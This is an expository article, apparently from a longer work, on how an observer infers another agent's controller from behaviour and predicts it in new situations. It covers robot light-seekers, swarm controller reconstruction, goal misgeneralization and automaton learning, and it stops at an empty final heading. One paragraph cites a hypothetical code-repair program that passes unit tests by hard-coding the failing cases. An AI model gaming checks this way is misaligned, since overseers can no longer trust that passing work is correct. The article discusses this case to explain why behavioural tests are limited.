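# Inferring another system's controller and predicting its behaviour in new situations

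## Controllers, observers and new situations

Agent modelling is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a machine builds a model of another system to predict its behaviour. The other system may be a robot, program, person or neural network. Early work came from game theory and game-playing programs, where a player gains by knowing an opponent's habits. In *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, Albrecht and Stone (2017) define a model broadly, as a function that takes part of the observed history and returns a prediction, such as the next action or the current goal. Models are most useful for predicting behaviour in situations that are not in the history, but those predictions are also the hardest to trust.

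In a simple example, a home camera runs software that tries to predict where a robot vacuum cleaner will go next. The cleaner is the *actor*, the system whose behaviour is being predicted, and the software is the *observer*. Each evening's recording of the cleaner's position, what lay in front of it and which way it turned is a *trajectory*. The *controller*, which machine-learning papers usually call a policy, is the part of the cleaner that converts bumper signals and a stored map of finished rooms into wheel movements. The camera records trajectories but never the controller, and a route the observer has memorised will be of little use once the owner moves the sofa.

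Written as mathematics, a controller is a function from the current observation *o* and the contents of memory *m* to a probability for each possible action *a*:

π(a | o, m)

After every step, an update rule, m′ = u(m, o, a), changes the memory. A deterministic controller puts probability 1 on a single action, while a person, or a program that randomises, spreads the probability over several. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) represents actors in nearly this form, with a set of internal states, a starting state, a policy and an update rule. The observer cannot read the memory, so it has to work from the past. Albrecht and Stone therefore write the actor's behaviour as P(a | H), the probability of an action given the whole history H. A new situation can look the same as an old one because the memory is hidden. For example, the cleaner faces the same kitchen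 door as yesterday, but today it has already cleaned the kitchen.

### The lamp example

Suppose someone films ten runs of a small wheeled robot. In every run, a lamp stands on the robot's right and the robot turns right. The rules "steer to the light" and "always turn right" both reproduce all ten runs.

An observer that starts at even odds between these two controllers is still at even odds after seeing the recording. By Bayes' rule, the new odds are the old odds multiplied by the ratio of the probabilities that the two controllers give to the recording. Both give it probability 1, so the ratio is 1, and it would still be 1 after ten thousand such runs. With the lamp on the left, one controller gives a left turn probability 1 and the other gives it probability 0, so a single run identifies the controller. Real robots sometimes turn the wrong way. If each controller does so 5% of the time,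 the ten original runs still leave the odds even, but one left turn with the lamp on the left moves them to 0.95/0.05, or 19 to 1, and a second moves them to 361 to 1.

The lamp on the left is a *distinguishing situation*, where two controllers that fit all the observations would act differently. If no such situation exists, the controllers are *behaviourally equivalent*, meaning that they give the same response, or the same probabilities of response, to every input after every history, even if they work differently inside. Nobody can test every input, so practical definitions are weaker. *On the Structural Non-Preservation of Epistemic Behaviour under Policy Transformation* (2026) defines equivalence relative to a chosen set of probes. By that definition, the two lamp controllers are equivalent if every probe has the lamp on the right.

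The eleventh run distinguishes only between the two candidates being considered. "Steer to the light" and "steer to the warmest object" are both consistent with its result, and telling them apart requires a test with a cold lamp or a dark heater. Albrecht and Stone describe the same problem in methods that assume the actor is one of several known types. If the true type is missing from the list, the predictions can be wrong, and the observer cannot detect this from the probabilities it assigns to the listed types.

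Psychologists use the same design on rats. The review *Place vs. Response Learning* describes a cross-shaped maze from Edward Tolman's laboratory in which a rat could find food by learning either a place or a turn. If training always starts from one arm, both habits lead to the food, but from the opposite arm they lead to different places. *Reversal Learning and Associative Memory Impairments in a BACHD Rat Model* used a start from the opposite arm as a probe for rats that had all met the same standard in training. Among normal two-month-old animals, 73% repeated the turn on the first probe and the rest went to the old place, so rats that had met the same standard were using different controllers.

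*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) trained agents by reward in CoinRun, a simple video game, with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. When the coin could then appear anywhere, the agents' behaviour suggested that they had learned "move right" rather than "move to the coin". *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of each training level. This small spread was enough to distinguish the two goals, and the resulting agent found coins anywhere.

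### Replaying, predicting more of the same, predicting something new

Replaying the recordings requires only a table of what the robot did at each moment of each film. The table reproduces those films perfectly but cannot predict an eleventh run. Predicting held-out runs of the same kind requires the observer to have found some regularity in the films. These runs are *in-distribution*, meaning they come from the same range of situations as the observations, though the observer did not use them for fitting. Both lamp controllers predict these runs correctly, so this test cannot show which of them the robot has. Predicting responses to inputs outside that range, which are *out-of-distribution*, requires the right controller or one that agrees with it on the inputs that come up.

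Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026), in *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, formalize this separation mathematically. A model of the actor gives its future actions for any sequence of future observations. A model of the joint process gives only the traces that this actor and this environment produce together. The paper also defines an intermediate model, the restricted model of the actor, which covers the observations that can arise in the actual interaction and returns a failure symbol for all others. On a film set where the lamp is never on the left, this model returns the failure symbol for "lamp on the left". An observer that still predicts an action for that observation is relying on an added assumption.

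Baltieri and colleagues give a worked example about modelling an environment that contains a hidden bit. One action resets the bit at random, and the other holds it fixed while noisy readings of it accumulate. Because the bit can be held for any length of time, the evidence can take infinitely many states, so a model that covers every sequence of actions needs infinitely many states. But when the environment is coupled to a controller that holds the bit at most twice before resetting it, five states are enough to predict everything that happens. A small model that predicts the recordings perfectly may therefore be small because the recordings cover only a narrow range of action sequences.

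Matching an actor's score is a weaker result than matching its actions. *Position* (2026), an argument for behavioural tests of artificial agents, gives a hypothetical example of two programs that repair faulty code. Both pass every unit test, one by hard-coding the failing cases and the other by correcting the fault. An observer that records only passes and failures cannot tell them apart, although the next unfamiliar input would probably reveal the difference.

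### Four kinds of novelty

Success with one kind of new situation does not carry over to another, so each kind needs its own test. Each test also needs a baseline, a simple rule that the observer must beat before its success counts as evidence of a good model.

*A new state in a known environment* occurs when, for example, the lamp in the filmed room has moved or the robot starts from an unfilmed corner. The experimenter has to hold out whole situations for the test, because holding out random frames would leave near-copies of them in the training data. A fair baseline copies the action from the most similar recorded moment.

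A new environment of the same family has the same rules, but its walls are in different places. An observer may predict poorly there if it has learned the original layout along with the actor's behaviour. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) extracted logical rules from agents in a small simulated warehouse, then counted how often those rules applied in other warehouses. They generally applied less often, especially in larger warehouses. A suitable baseline ignores the layout and always predicts the actor's most common action.

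A new situation may change the environment's dynamics, which are the rules by which it changes in response to actions. The same action in the same state then has a different result. *NovelGym* (2024), a test environment for agents, treats such changes separately from changes of layout or objects. If the lamp robot is moved to a polished floor, a reflex controller issues the same commands for the same inputs, but the robot drifts into positions, and so receives inputs, that nobody filmed. A controller that plans and has detected the slipping issues different commands. The test's description must therefore state whether the actor has had a chance to learn of the change. The natural baseline is the prediction that held under the old dynamics.

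The actor may be a new robot, of which the observer has seen little or nothing, though it has studied many others. The baseline is then the average behaviour of the earlier robots or, if a few recordings of the new robot exist, that robot's most common choice.

Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, run several of these tests separately. Their simulated pedestrians each walk to one of 24 destinations, and some wrongly believe that certain destinations are closed. The observer, a neural network, learned from 15 pedestrians. It was then tested on new walks by the same pedestrians, walks by pedestrians with freshly drawn preferences, and patterns of false belief absent from training. After half a walk, it predicted the destination correctly in 36.3% of cases for familiar pedestrians and 36.1% for new ones. A baseline that used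 only the destinations of ten earlier walks scored 12.3% and 15.4%. A reference method built with knowledge of how the simulated pedestrians choose their routes scored 34.8% and 40.4%.

So the network transferred well to new actors and clearly beat the crude rule, but it was weak when given the complete path. It then reached 55.6% on familiar pedestrians, against 93.1% for the reference method. A complete path includes the destination, so a rule that took the last point as the destination would have beaten the network. Doering and colleagues attribute the problem to an averaging step that reduces the weight given to the end of the path.

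Simple rules have sometimes predicted behaviour better than elaborate models. In *What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction*, Schöller, Aravantinos and colleagues (2019) found that assuming people keep walking at the same speed in the same direction could outperform the best neural predictors of the time. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent that had trained on 100,000 levels with the coin at the right-hand end collected the coin in 59.13% of levels. A baseline that moved and jumped rightwards at random collected it in 55.50%, so the agent's score is only weak evidence that it was seeking coins.

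Whether a situation is new also depends on whose experience is in question. *NovelGym* gives the example of a mirrored layout, which is new to an agent that assumes a fixed floor plan but may not be new to one that steers by laser range-finder. A situation can also be new only to the observer, for example if a robot vacuum cleaner has already driven around many sofas that the observer's camera never filmed.

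### Forms of model

An observer can hold its model of the actor in several forms, and each brings its own assumption about cases outside the record.

| Form | What the observer keeps | What it assumes about a new case |
|---|---|---|
| Stored examples | Recorded situations and the actions that followed | The actor will do what it did in the most similar recorded case, and the observer measures similarity by the features that matter to the actor |
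| Cloned controller | A function that the observer fits directly to pairs of situation and action (*behavioural cloning*) | The fitted pattern continues beyond the recorded range |
| Goal plus planner | An inferred goal or reward, with a method for computing actions that serve it | The actor keeps the goal and pursues it about as well as the planner would |
| Program | Short code that reproduces the recorded actions | The actor keeps to the same routine, and the code's conditions cover the new case |
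| Description of internals | An account of the mechanism inside the actor | The mechanism works the same way on new inputs, and no unexamined part takes over |

With the lamp on the left, stored examples will probably predict a right turn, since they contain only right turns. A cloned controller may turn either way, depending on which feature of the films it learned during fitting. A planner combined with an inferred goal predicts a left turn if that goal is the light. Inferring the goal from behaviour is called *inverse reinforcement learning*, and many different rewards usually fit the same behaviour.

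Storing examples can also require a very large table. Albrecht and Stone note that if the actor's choice depends on the last *n* observations, each with *m* possible values, the observer may need up to mⁿ entries. For five observations with ten possible values each, that is 100,000. Compact representations avoid the table by assuming a structure, which then determines what they predict in situations with no stored example.

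Jha and colleagues' method represents an actor's controller as a program. A large language model writes many candidate Python programs that might explain what the actor has done, and Bayes' rule weights them. Each program assigns probability 1 − ε to the action it predicts and divides ε among the others, so programs that often predict wrongly lose weight. The method watched a scripted actor for 20 steps in one grid world, then predicted its next ten actions in a different one without refitting. It was less accurate in the new world than in the original, but still more accurate than a behaviour-cloning network, a language model asked directly for the next action, and a method that infers goals and beliefs.

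Those actors were following hand-written scripts, which suits a model made of scripts. In a household simulator where the actors were language-model agents, forcing the programs into a strict state-machine form did significantly worse than leaving the code open-ended. Jha and colleagues also favour short programs, a preference with good theoretical support. In the lamp case, this preference would select "always turn right" because it is the shorter of the two programs, even though the films give no evidence for choosing it over the other.

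### The same behaviour from different insides

A model can predict an actor perfectly even if the two are built quite differently. A robot that turns to the light may have a single wire from each light sensor to a wheel, or it may have a camera, a map and a route planner. If both designs respond identically to every input, an observer can predict the robot's behaviour without knowing which one it has. *Agent policies from higher-order causal functions* (2025) proves that deterministic agents can update their memories by different rules and still behave identically. Matching responses and matching wiring are therefore separate results in experiments where one robot reconstructs another's neural controller.

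Different goals can also explain the same behaviour. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) compare describing a system's behaviour as the work of an internal mechanism with describing it as the best pursuit of some goal given some beliefs. They show that every system has a description of the second kind, though possibly a trivial one, and that in general many such descriptions fit. Good predictions are therefore a reason to use a goal-based model, but only weak evidence that anything inside the actor represents the goal.

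An observer that also has to act can save work by ignoring internal differences that don't affect the other system's behaviour. *Exploiting Model Equivalences for Solving Interactive Dynamic Influence Diagrams* (2014) considers an agent that plans around another agent while unsure which of many models describes that other agent. The planner can keep one model from each behaviourally equivalent group, give it the group's combined probability, and reach the same solution as if it had kept them all.

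All of this depends on equivalence over the inputs that will actually occur, which a finite set of recordings rarely establishes. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) derive bounds on what an observer can infer from behaviour alone about an actor in unseen environments. Beyond such bounds, the actor's inner construction becomes useful again as evidence. Someone who opened the lamp robot and found no light sensor could rule out "steer to the light" without filming another run.

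## Robots that reconstruct another robot's controller

Kim and Lipson (2009), in *Towards a "Theory of Mind" in Simulated Robots*, simulated something close to the lamp example. They evolved a small neural network that steered a wheeled robot towards a light, then had an observer reconstruct the network from the robot's movements. Kim and Cho (2015), in *Inference of other's internal neural models from active observation*, repeated the experiment with fuller measurements.

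Psychologists call the ability to attribute beliefs, goals and intentions to others "theory of mind". *Beyond Theory of Mind in Robotics* (2026) describes Scassellati's 2002 paper on a humanoid robot as the first systematic attempt to bring the idea into robotics. Many later systems chose among a few discrete mental states, such as whether another character had seen them. Kim and Lipson wanted their observer to recover a whole controller with continuous inputs and outputs.

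### The actor and the search for its network

The 2015 actor was a simulated robot with three wheels and two light sensors. Its network had two inputs, three hidden neurons and two outputs, which set the speed and the steering angle. That makes 12 connection weights and 5 biases, or 17 parameters. Kim and Cho started from 20 random networks, made one mutated copy of each, kept the 20 that stayed closest to the light, and repeated this for 50 generations. Every weight *w* had its own mutation size σ, which also mutated:

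σ′ = σ · exp(τ · N₁)

w′ = w + σ′ · N₂

Here N₁ and N₂ are random draws from a standard normal distribution, and τ depends on the number of weights (about 0.35 for 17 weights). Kim and Cho kept the evolution short because they did not need an efficient light-follower. The resulting robot's behaviour varied with its starting point, and it did not simply drive straight to the light.

The observer received the positions of the robot and the light, but not the robot's heading, sensor readings or network weights. It also had the physics simulator, so it could install any candidate network in a copy of the robot and test where the copy drove. The robot's body, sensors and dynamics were given in advance, so the observer had to infer only the controller.

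To find it, Kim and Cho used the estimation-exploration algorithm, which Bongard and Lipson had developed for reverse engineering. A four-legged robot had earlier used the algorithm to work out the shape of its own body. The 2015 version runs as follows:

1. The observer records the actor driving to the light from the centre of the environment.
2. In the estimation step, the observer runs five separate evolutionary searches for networks whose simulated paths match the recorded one. The best network from each search becomes a candidate.
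3. In the exploration step, the observer simulates all five candidates from 100 starting points on a 10 × 10 grid, and adds up the differences between their paths at each point.
4. The actor starts from the point with the largest disagreement, and the observer adds its real path to the record.
5. The observer returns to step 2 with all the recorded paths, and begins each search from the networks it had reached in the previous cycle.

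Choosing the situations in which to watch the actor is called *active observation*. The situation where the five candidates disagree most helps distinguish between them, and the observer can find it without knowing the right answer. After the first cycle, the candidates made similar predictions near the centre and very different ones near the corner at (−5, −5), so the second run started there. This method can miss an error that all five candidates share, because they don't disagree where it occurs. The next section covers proofs about what such queries can reveal.

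### What active observation contributed

Kim and Cho measured progress by the total error, the summed difference between the actor's real paths and the candidates' predictions over all 100 starting points. The observer never used this figure. Kim and Cho ran each condition ten times, with up to ten cycles per run.

| Network structure | Searches reuse earlier networks | Disagreement decides the next starting point | Total error after ten cycles |
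|---|---|---|---|
| Known | No | No | 11,336 ± 4,015 |
| Known | No | Yes | 10,613 ± 2,292 |
| Known | Yes | No | 9,419 ± 2,902 |
| Known | Yes | Yes | 7,912 ± 1,913 |
| Unknown | Yes | Yes | 12,772 ± 3,482 |

Active observation and the reuse of earlier networks together cut the total error by 30%, a statistically significant difference. The separate contribution of active observation is less certain. It cut the error by 6% on its own and by 16%, from 9,419 to 7,912, when the searches also reused earlier networks. Kim and Cho list no significance test for the 16% difference. A t-test on the published means and spreads gives a p-value of about 0.2, so that difference could be due to chance.

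In the last row, the observer did not know how many hidden neurons the actor had or how they were connected, so the search had to add and remove neurons and links as well as adjust weights. The error was higher than in any condition with a known structure. The figure of 12,772 is probably optimistic, because Kim and Cho tried six limits on network size and this was the lowest total error. In practice, an observer could not choose the limit that way, because calculating the total error requires the actor's real path from every starting point.

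These totals are only useful for comparing versions of the method. Kim and Cho give no total error for a simple rule such as "the robot drives straight to the light", so the table cannot show whether the best version predicted well.

### Luring the robot into a trap

Kim and Cho used that rule as a baseline in a second test, in which the observer had to lure the actor into a trap by moving the light. The trap lay halfway along the straight line from the actor to a light 20 units away. Under the rule, the actor would follow this line, so the baseline left the light where it was. The observer simulated 100 other light positions at the same distance and chose the one whose predicted path passed closest to the trap. The error was the smallest distance between the actor's real path and the trap.

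In one trial, the observer moved the light to (18.6, −7.4) and the robot passed within 0.14 units of the trap, compared with 3.85 for the straight-line guess. Over 100 directions, errors averaged 0.39 for the observer and 2.07 for the straight-line guess. This is good evidence that the reconstructed network predicted paths the observer had not recorded.

When the observer also had to discover the network's structure, it outperformed the straight-line baseline only for directions from 0 to π/2, a quarter of the circle. Its error there averaged 0.72, against 1.28 for the baseline.

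Kim and Cho do not explain this, but their coordinates suggest a reason. The starting points ran from −5 to 25 on both axes, and the first run began at the centre, halfway between the origin and the light, so the light was at about (20, 20). The actor began every run facing the same way. From about four-fifths of the 100 starting points, the light therefore lay in the quarter from 0 to π/2, and the recorded runs may have held little evidence about the other directions. An observer that knew the structure could still predict paths in those directions, but one that had to find a structure apparently could not. Kim and Cho's conclusion that it inferred the model "with a low rate of error" is therefore too generous.

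Kim and Lipson had used the same kind of test in 2009, with less consistent results. They worked in two simulators, PhysX and EnKi. EnKi models the e-puck, a small two-wheeled research robot. In one version, the actor also had sensors for the trap and had learned to avoid it. The observer predicted with either a single network or an ensemble of all five candidates. In a second paper, *Towards a simple Robotic Theory of Mind* (2009), they added physical e-pucks.

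| Setting | Straight-line guess | Single network | Ensemble of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhysX | 5.93 | 3.87 | 1.10 |
| PhysX, actor senses the trap | 18.21 | 18.29 | 11.97 |
| EnKi | 10.75 | 0.89 | 29.08 |
| Physical e-pucks | 34.80 | 26.59 | Not tried |

Kim and Lipson write that the observer's error was substantially lower than the baseline's "for all cases", and the second paper repeats the claim. This is true only if one picks the better of the two methods for each setting after seeing the results. With trap sensors, the single network did no better than the straight-line baseline (18.29 against 18.21). In EnKi, the ensemble did far worse than the baseline (29.08 against 10.75), which Kim and Lipson report but do not explain. In practice, an observer would have to pick a method beforehand, and either one would have failed to beat the baseline in one of the settings.

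In the physical test, motion-capture cameras recorded the e-puck's real paths. The observer then searched for candidate controllers and good light positions in a simulator that Kim and Lipson had adjusted to match the real sensors and wheels. Average error fell from 34.80 to 26.59, with margins of 7.66 and 9.33, but over only ten trials, so the result is weak evidence that the method works outside simulation.

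Even successful observers reconstructed networks that differed from the actor's. In 2009, the original and reconstructed networks had different weights but gave very similar speeds and steering angles for most sensor readings. In any such network, different sets of weights can produce the same behaviour. For example, reordering the three hidden neurons of the 2015 actor gives six sets of weights with exactly the same behaviour. Kim and Cho accept that observation alone cannot recover the exact original.

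### Robots that react to one another

Kim and Cho could compare paths point by point because a candidate that starts where the actor started faces the same light. In a group of robots, what each one senses depends on where the others are, so a correct candidate can take a different path. In *Turing learning*, Li, Gauci and Groß (2016) proved that ordinary curve fitting finds the wrong controller in such cases.

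The actors are simulated e-puck robots that gather into a cluster. Each has one sensor, which detects whether another robot is straight ahead. Its controller consists of four numbers, which are the left and right wheel speeds for each of the two possible readings. The left wheel runs at −0.7 when the sensor detects nothing and at 1.0 when it detects a robot. The observer records the robots' movements but not their sensor readings.

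Suppose the actor's wheel speed is y₁ with probability p and y₂ otherwise. A candidate uses speeds x₁ and x₂ with the same probabilities, but its sensor readings are independent of the actor's. The expected squared difference between the two speeds is

D = p²(x₁ − y₁)² + p(1 − p)(x₁ − y₂)² + (1 − p)p(x₂ − y₁)² + (1 − p)²(x₂ − y₂)²

Setting the derivatives with respect to x₁ and x₂ to zero gives the same answer for both:

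x₁ = x₂ = p·y₁ + (1 − p)·y₂

The candidate with the lowest error therefore ignores its sensor and always drives at the actor's average speed. Li and colleagues confirmed this in simulation. The robots detected nothing 91.2% of the time, so the left wheel's average speed was −0.55. A search that minimised squared error settled on a left-wheel speed of about −0.54 for both sensor readings. More recordings of the same kind would not help, because the problem is the measure of fit.

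Turing Learning, the alternative from Li and colleagues, evolves two populations against each other. The first consists of candidate controllers, which drive a replica robot placed among the real ones. The second consists of classifiers, small neural networks that take ten seconds of an individual's speed and turning and classify it as a real robot or the replica. Selection favours candidates that classifiers mistake for real robots, and classifiers that tell the two apart. The best candidates matched the four true wheel speeds with average errors of 0.01 to 0.07, on a scale from −1 to 1. In a test on 1,000 random controllers, over 89% of the reconstructions had a mean error below 0.05. Li and colleagues also report success with physical e-puck robots.

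The task becomes easier when the observer knows which parts the controller can contain. *Behaviour trees* are controllers that arrange simple conditions and actions in a branching structure. *Understandable Controller Extraction from Video Observations of Swarms* (2022) reports exactly recovering 75 of 100 such trees from simulated swarms. In *Inferring and Learning Multi-Robot Policies from Observations* (2019), Pierpaoli, Ravichandar and colleagues gave their observer a library of five known group behaviours, such as following a leader or forming a circle. The observer identified which behaviour a team was using at each moment, as long as the team did not switch too quickly. A neural network then learned when to switch, and a second team used it to guard an area from intruders. Pierpaoli and colleagues tested the network in the same scenario where the first team was recorded, so their result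 is evidence of good imitation rather than of prediction in new situations.

### Predicting a path from pictures

In *Visual behavior modelling for robotic theory of mind*, Chen, Vondrick and Lipson (2021) used a neural network as the observer and did not try to reconstruct a controller. The network received an overhead picture of a scene and produced a picture of how the scene would end. In the predicted picture, the robot's path appears as a dark smear, and any green circle the robot reaches (its "food") disappears.

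A physical robot followed one of four programmed routines in a small playpen. Three took it to a green circle, one in a straight line, one along a path with a single bend and one in a zigzag. In the fourth, it drove straight to the circle unless a red obstacle blocked its line of sight, in which case it stayed still. The observer received a picture that included the first half of the path for the first three routines, but only the opening scene for the fourth.

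Chen and colleagues recorded 2,400 pairs of pictures and kept 20% for testing, then enlarged both sets by rotating and reflecting the pictures. The observer succeeded in 98.5% of the test cases. Columbia University's announcement, Evarts's *Robot Displays a Glimmer of Empathy to a Partner Robot* (2021), reports this as 98 times out of 100 "across varying situations". The test scenes were new, but all four routines had appeared in training, so the test was in-distribution.

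The scoring was also lenient, counting a prediction as a success if the path came within one robot's diameter of the target circle. In three of the routines the robot always reaches the circle, so a rule that draws a line from the robot to the circle would pass. The article reports no score for such a rule. Chen and colleagues also left out 6.65% of the cases because their software could not score them reliably.

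Their next experiment was a better test of what the observer had learned. Each scene had two green circles, and the robot drove to the nearest one it could see. At first, the observer trained only on scenes where the nearest circle was in view. The rules "drive to the nearest circle" and "drive to the nearest visible circle" produce the same path in all of these scenes, as the two lamp controllers did when the lamp was on the right. The observer was right in 97.3% of new scenes of this kind, but in only 56.82% of scenes where the obstacle hid the nearest circle.

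Chen and colleagues then trained the observer on an equal mix of both kinds of scene, and its accuracy rose to 98.21% with the nearest circle visible and 100% with it hidden. The observer could learn the effect of the robot's line of sight, but it needed recordings of situations where line of sight made a difference. Evarts correctly stresses that nobody told the observer about the robot's limited view, though the training pictures showed its effects.

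### Opponents that respond to the observer

All of this is early work with simple actors. Later experiments put the observer in the same space as the actor, so that the observer's own movements affect what it is trying to predict. In *Visual Perspective Taking for Opponent Behavior Modeling*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021) had two small physical robots play hide-and-seek. Given one picture of its surroundings and a path it might follow, the hider predicted where the seeker would be and what the seeker would see up to about 25 seconds later. A second network used the predicted view to predict whether the seeker would catch the hider, and was right in 88.39% of cases. The hider could therefore compare the seeker's likely responses to several plans before moving. The seeker always used the same strategy, chasing the hider when it was visible and searching for it otherwise.

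Model race cars have to make such predictions faster. *M-Predictive Spliner* (Imholz, Brunner and colleagues, 2025) fits curves to the positions and speeds of several opponents and uses them to plan overtaking, with a success rate of up to 91.65% on a physical car at one-tenth scale. The method extends the opponents' recorded paths without inferring a controller, so it should work while they keep to their usual lines but gives little help in predicting how one would react to an unfamiliar manoeuvre.

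Lee, Nam and colleagues (2026) tried to infer how an opponent drives in *Kernel-based Metrics Learning for Uncertain Opponent Vehicle Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Racing*. A neural network condensed the last ten time steps of both cars' movement into a short description of the opponent's policy. A statistical model then used this description to predict the opponent's next positions and estimate the uncertainty of its predictions. The opponent either blocked the other car or ignored it, and the training data included both styles.

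Over 20 races, the observer's mean squared error was 0.139 across the track and 0.244 along it. A rule that assumed constant speed and turning rate had errors of 0.584 and 0.746. The car using the learned predictions averaged 0.95 overtakes per race and had no major collisions, while the car using the simple rule averaged 0.55 overtakes and 0.30 major collisions.

Lee and colleagues also tested a predictor that received the opponent's current plan. It was more accurate along the track (error 0.178) but less accurate across it (error 0.217). They attribute this to the plan being only a snapshot, which the opponent revises as the other car moves. To predict an actor over several steps, an observer therefore needs to know how the actor will respond to what happens next, as well as what it currently intends.

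### Which situations were new

Most of these tests used new states in a familiar environment: an unrecorded starting point, a moved light or a new arrangement of circles. The light-seeking experiments give the clearest evidence for this kind of prediction, because Kim and Cho compared the observer with a simple rule over a full circle of directions.

Fewer experiments changed the environment. Li and colleagues inferred 30 versions of the gathering controller from groups of 11 robots, then ran them in groups of 50. They found no significant difference from the original controller in how tightly the robots gathered. They also tested a behaviour in which robots push objects together, increasing the numbers from 5 robots and 10 objects to 25 robots and 50 objects. Here, 26 of 30 reconstructed controllers showed no significant difference from the original. This was a demanding test because a large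 group can amplify small errors in individual behaviour, but failing to find a difference does not prove that the controllers are equivalent.

Chen and colleagues changed how the scenes looked in a simulated copy of the playpen. The observer still predicted well when the robot, obstacle or circles changed size. It became less accurate when the colours of the food and the obstacle shifted 40% of the way towards each other, and failed at 60%. The robot's routine had not changed, so these failures came from how the observer recognised objects. Jha and colleagues avoided this problem in their household simulator by giving the observer a written description of the scene instead of pictures. Their program-writing method also transferred to new grid worlds.

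Neither the light-seeking experiments nor Chen and colleagues' playpen tests changed the environment's dynamics. In the physical e-puck test, the observer's simulator differed from the real world, but the actor stayed in the real world throughout.

Tests on new actors were also rare. Kim and Cho's observer modelled one actor from scratch, without the experience of other actors that the observers trained on many agents in a later section had. Lee and colleagues did test their method against an opponent with an unseen driving style, which cooperated by moving out of the other car's way. The method gave the opponent's actual positions a higher probability than a version without its main new component did. They report no position errors or overtaking rates for these races, and no comparison with the constant-speed rule, so the test shows that the method judged its uncertainty about a new driver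 better, but not how accurately it predicted the driver's path.

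## When behaviour alone can determine a controller

Kim and Cho's observer reconstructed networks that predicted new paths well, but without proof that they would steer correctly from an untried starting point. Such proofs exist for some classes of controller. They do not assume that the actor has goals. They assume that the observer has only inputs and outputs, and establish how many it needs and how varied they must be.

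### Experiments on sealed machines

The oldest results concern finite-state machines. Such a machine has a fixed number of internal states, each with its own output, and its next state depends only on its current state and the input. In *Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956), the mathematician Edward Moore imagined an experimenter who can press a machine's buttons and read its outputs but cannot open it.

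If the experimenter knows that the machine has at most *n* states, a finite experiment can be enough. Suppose two candidate machines have *n* states each. We can sort all 2*n* states into groups by their output, then repeatedly split any group whose members move to different groups on the same input. Each round separates states whose outputs first differ one input later than those separated in the round before. Once a round splits nothing, no later round can either. There are at most 2*n* groups, so fewer than 2*n* rounds can split anything. If the two machines behave differently, their outputs must therefore differ on some sequence of at most 2*n* − 1 inputs.

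For a machine with two buttons and at most three states, the observer can try all 2⁵ = 32 sequences of five inputs, resetting the machine before each one. Any candidate with at most three states that matches the machine on all 32 will also match it on sequences of any length, including those nobody has tried. This guarantee depends on the limit of three states.

Without a limit on the machine's number of states, no finite experiment is enough to identify it. Suppose the observer's longest run had *N* inputs. Another machine could count its inputs, match the observer's candidate for the first *N*, and then give different outputs. It would need many more states than the candidate, but the observer has no grounds for ruling it out. Moore proved that for any machine and any finite experiment, some other machine gives the same results in that experiment and different results in another.

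The observer may also be unable to reset the machine, in which case one test can destroy evidence that another would have provided. Suppose the observer knows the machine's full design but not whether it is in state 1, 2 or 3, and all three states give the same output. Pressing button A moves the machine to the same state from either 1 or 3, so no later input can reveal which of those two it started in. Pressing button B does the same for states 1 and 2. Each button can answer part of the question, but the observer can press only one of them first. A robot that remembers earlier tests presents the same difficulty.

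### Learning a machine by asking questions

Trying every sequence soon becomes impractical. With ten states and two buttons, there are 2¹⁹ = 524,288 sequences of the required length. The L* algorithm, which Angluin (1987) introduced in *Learning Regular Sets from Queries and Counterexamples*, usually needs far fewer trials because it uses two kinds of query. A *membership* query returns the machine's response to one chosen sequence. An *equivalence* query checks whether a complete candidate machine is correct and, if it isn't, returns a sequence on which it fails.

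A robot receives a bump (B) or a clear reading (C) at each step. It reverses whenever its last two readings were both bumps, and otherwise drives forward. An observer who does not know this rule first asks three membership questions and learns that the robot drives forward after no readings, after B and after C. The simplest candidate has one state and always drives forward, so the observer proposes it in an equivalence question. The answer is no, with BB as the counterexample.

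The observer adds B and BB to its table, along with the sequences that extend them by one reading. It now finds that "nothing" and B look the same, since the robot drives forward after both, but one more bump leads to different results. They must therefore be different states. The observer adds a column for the effect of one more bump:

| Readings so far | Does the robot reverse? | Would it reverse after one more bump? |
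|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| B | No | Yes |
| BB | Yes | Yes |
| C | No | No |
| BC | No | No |
| BBB | Yes | Yes |
| BBC | No | No |

The table has three different patterns of answers, and each becomes a state. To find which state a reading leads to, the observer adds the reading to the sequence and looks up the result. For example, BBC has the same pattern as "none", so a clear reading after two bumps returns the robot to its starting state. The answer to the second equivalence question confirms that the resulting machine is correct. The process took 11 membership questions and two equivalence questions.

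Every counterexample reveals at least one more state, so a machine with *n* distinguishable states needs at most *n* equivalence questions. *L\* Search and Inference of Deterministic Finite Automata* (2016), which explains a slightly later version of the algorithm, gives a running time polynomial in the size of the smallest machine with the right behaviour. L\* recovers only this smallest machine. If the robot's real program had 300 states but behaved like the three-state machine in the table, the observer would still find three states.

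Engineers use L* to design and verify systems. Fisman's *Inferring Regular Languages and ω-Languages* lists difficulties in scaling the method and in extending it to endless sequences of inputs, which are the usual way to describe systems that keep responding indefinitely.

### The lock that almost never opens

In most real cases, nobody can answer an equivalence question. An observer can use random tests instead, and Angluin's *Queries and Concept Learning* (1987) compares the two approaches. If a candidate is wrong on more than 1% of the sequences from a random source, the probability that it passes 300 independent tests from that source is below 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A candidate that passes is therefore probably at least 99% accurate on sequences from that source, but the test gives no guarantee for sequences from other sources.

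A combination lock shows how much the equivalence question contributes. Suppose an electronic lock resets itself before each attempt and opens only on one 20-digit binary string. It needs 22 states: one for each number of correct digits so far, from 0 to 20, and one for a failed attempt. But there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible strings, and without the equivalence question the observer may have to try them all. No method avoids this, because a failed attempt rules out only the string tried and looks the same whichever of the remaining strings is the code.

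After 300 random strings fail, the observer would reasonably guess that the lock never opens. This guess is wrong on fewer than one in a million random strings, but the exception is the only input that matters to the owner. If the observer could ask a real equivalence question, it would immediately receive the code as a counterexample. Knowing that a controller is small therefore doesn't make it easy to identify unless the observer can also find the situations that distinguish it from other candidates.

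### Inputs that vary enough

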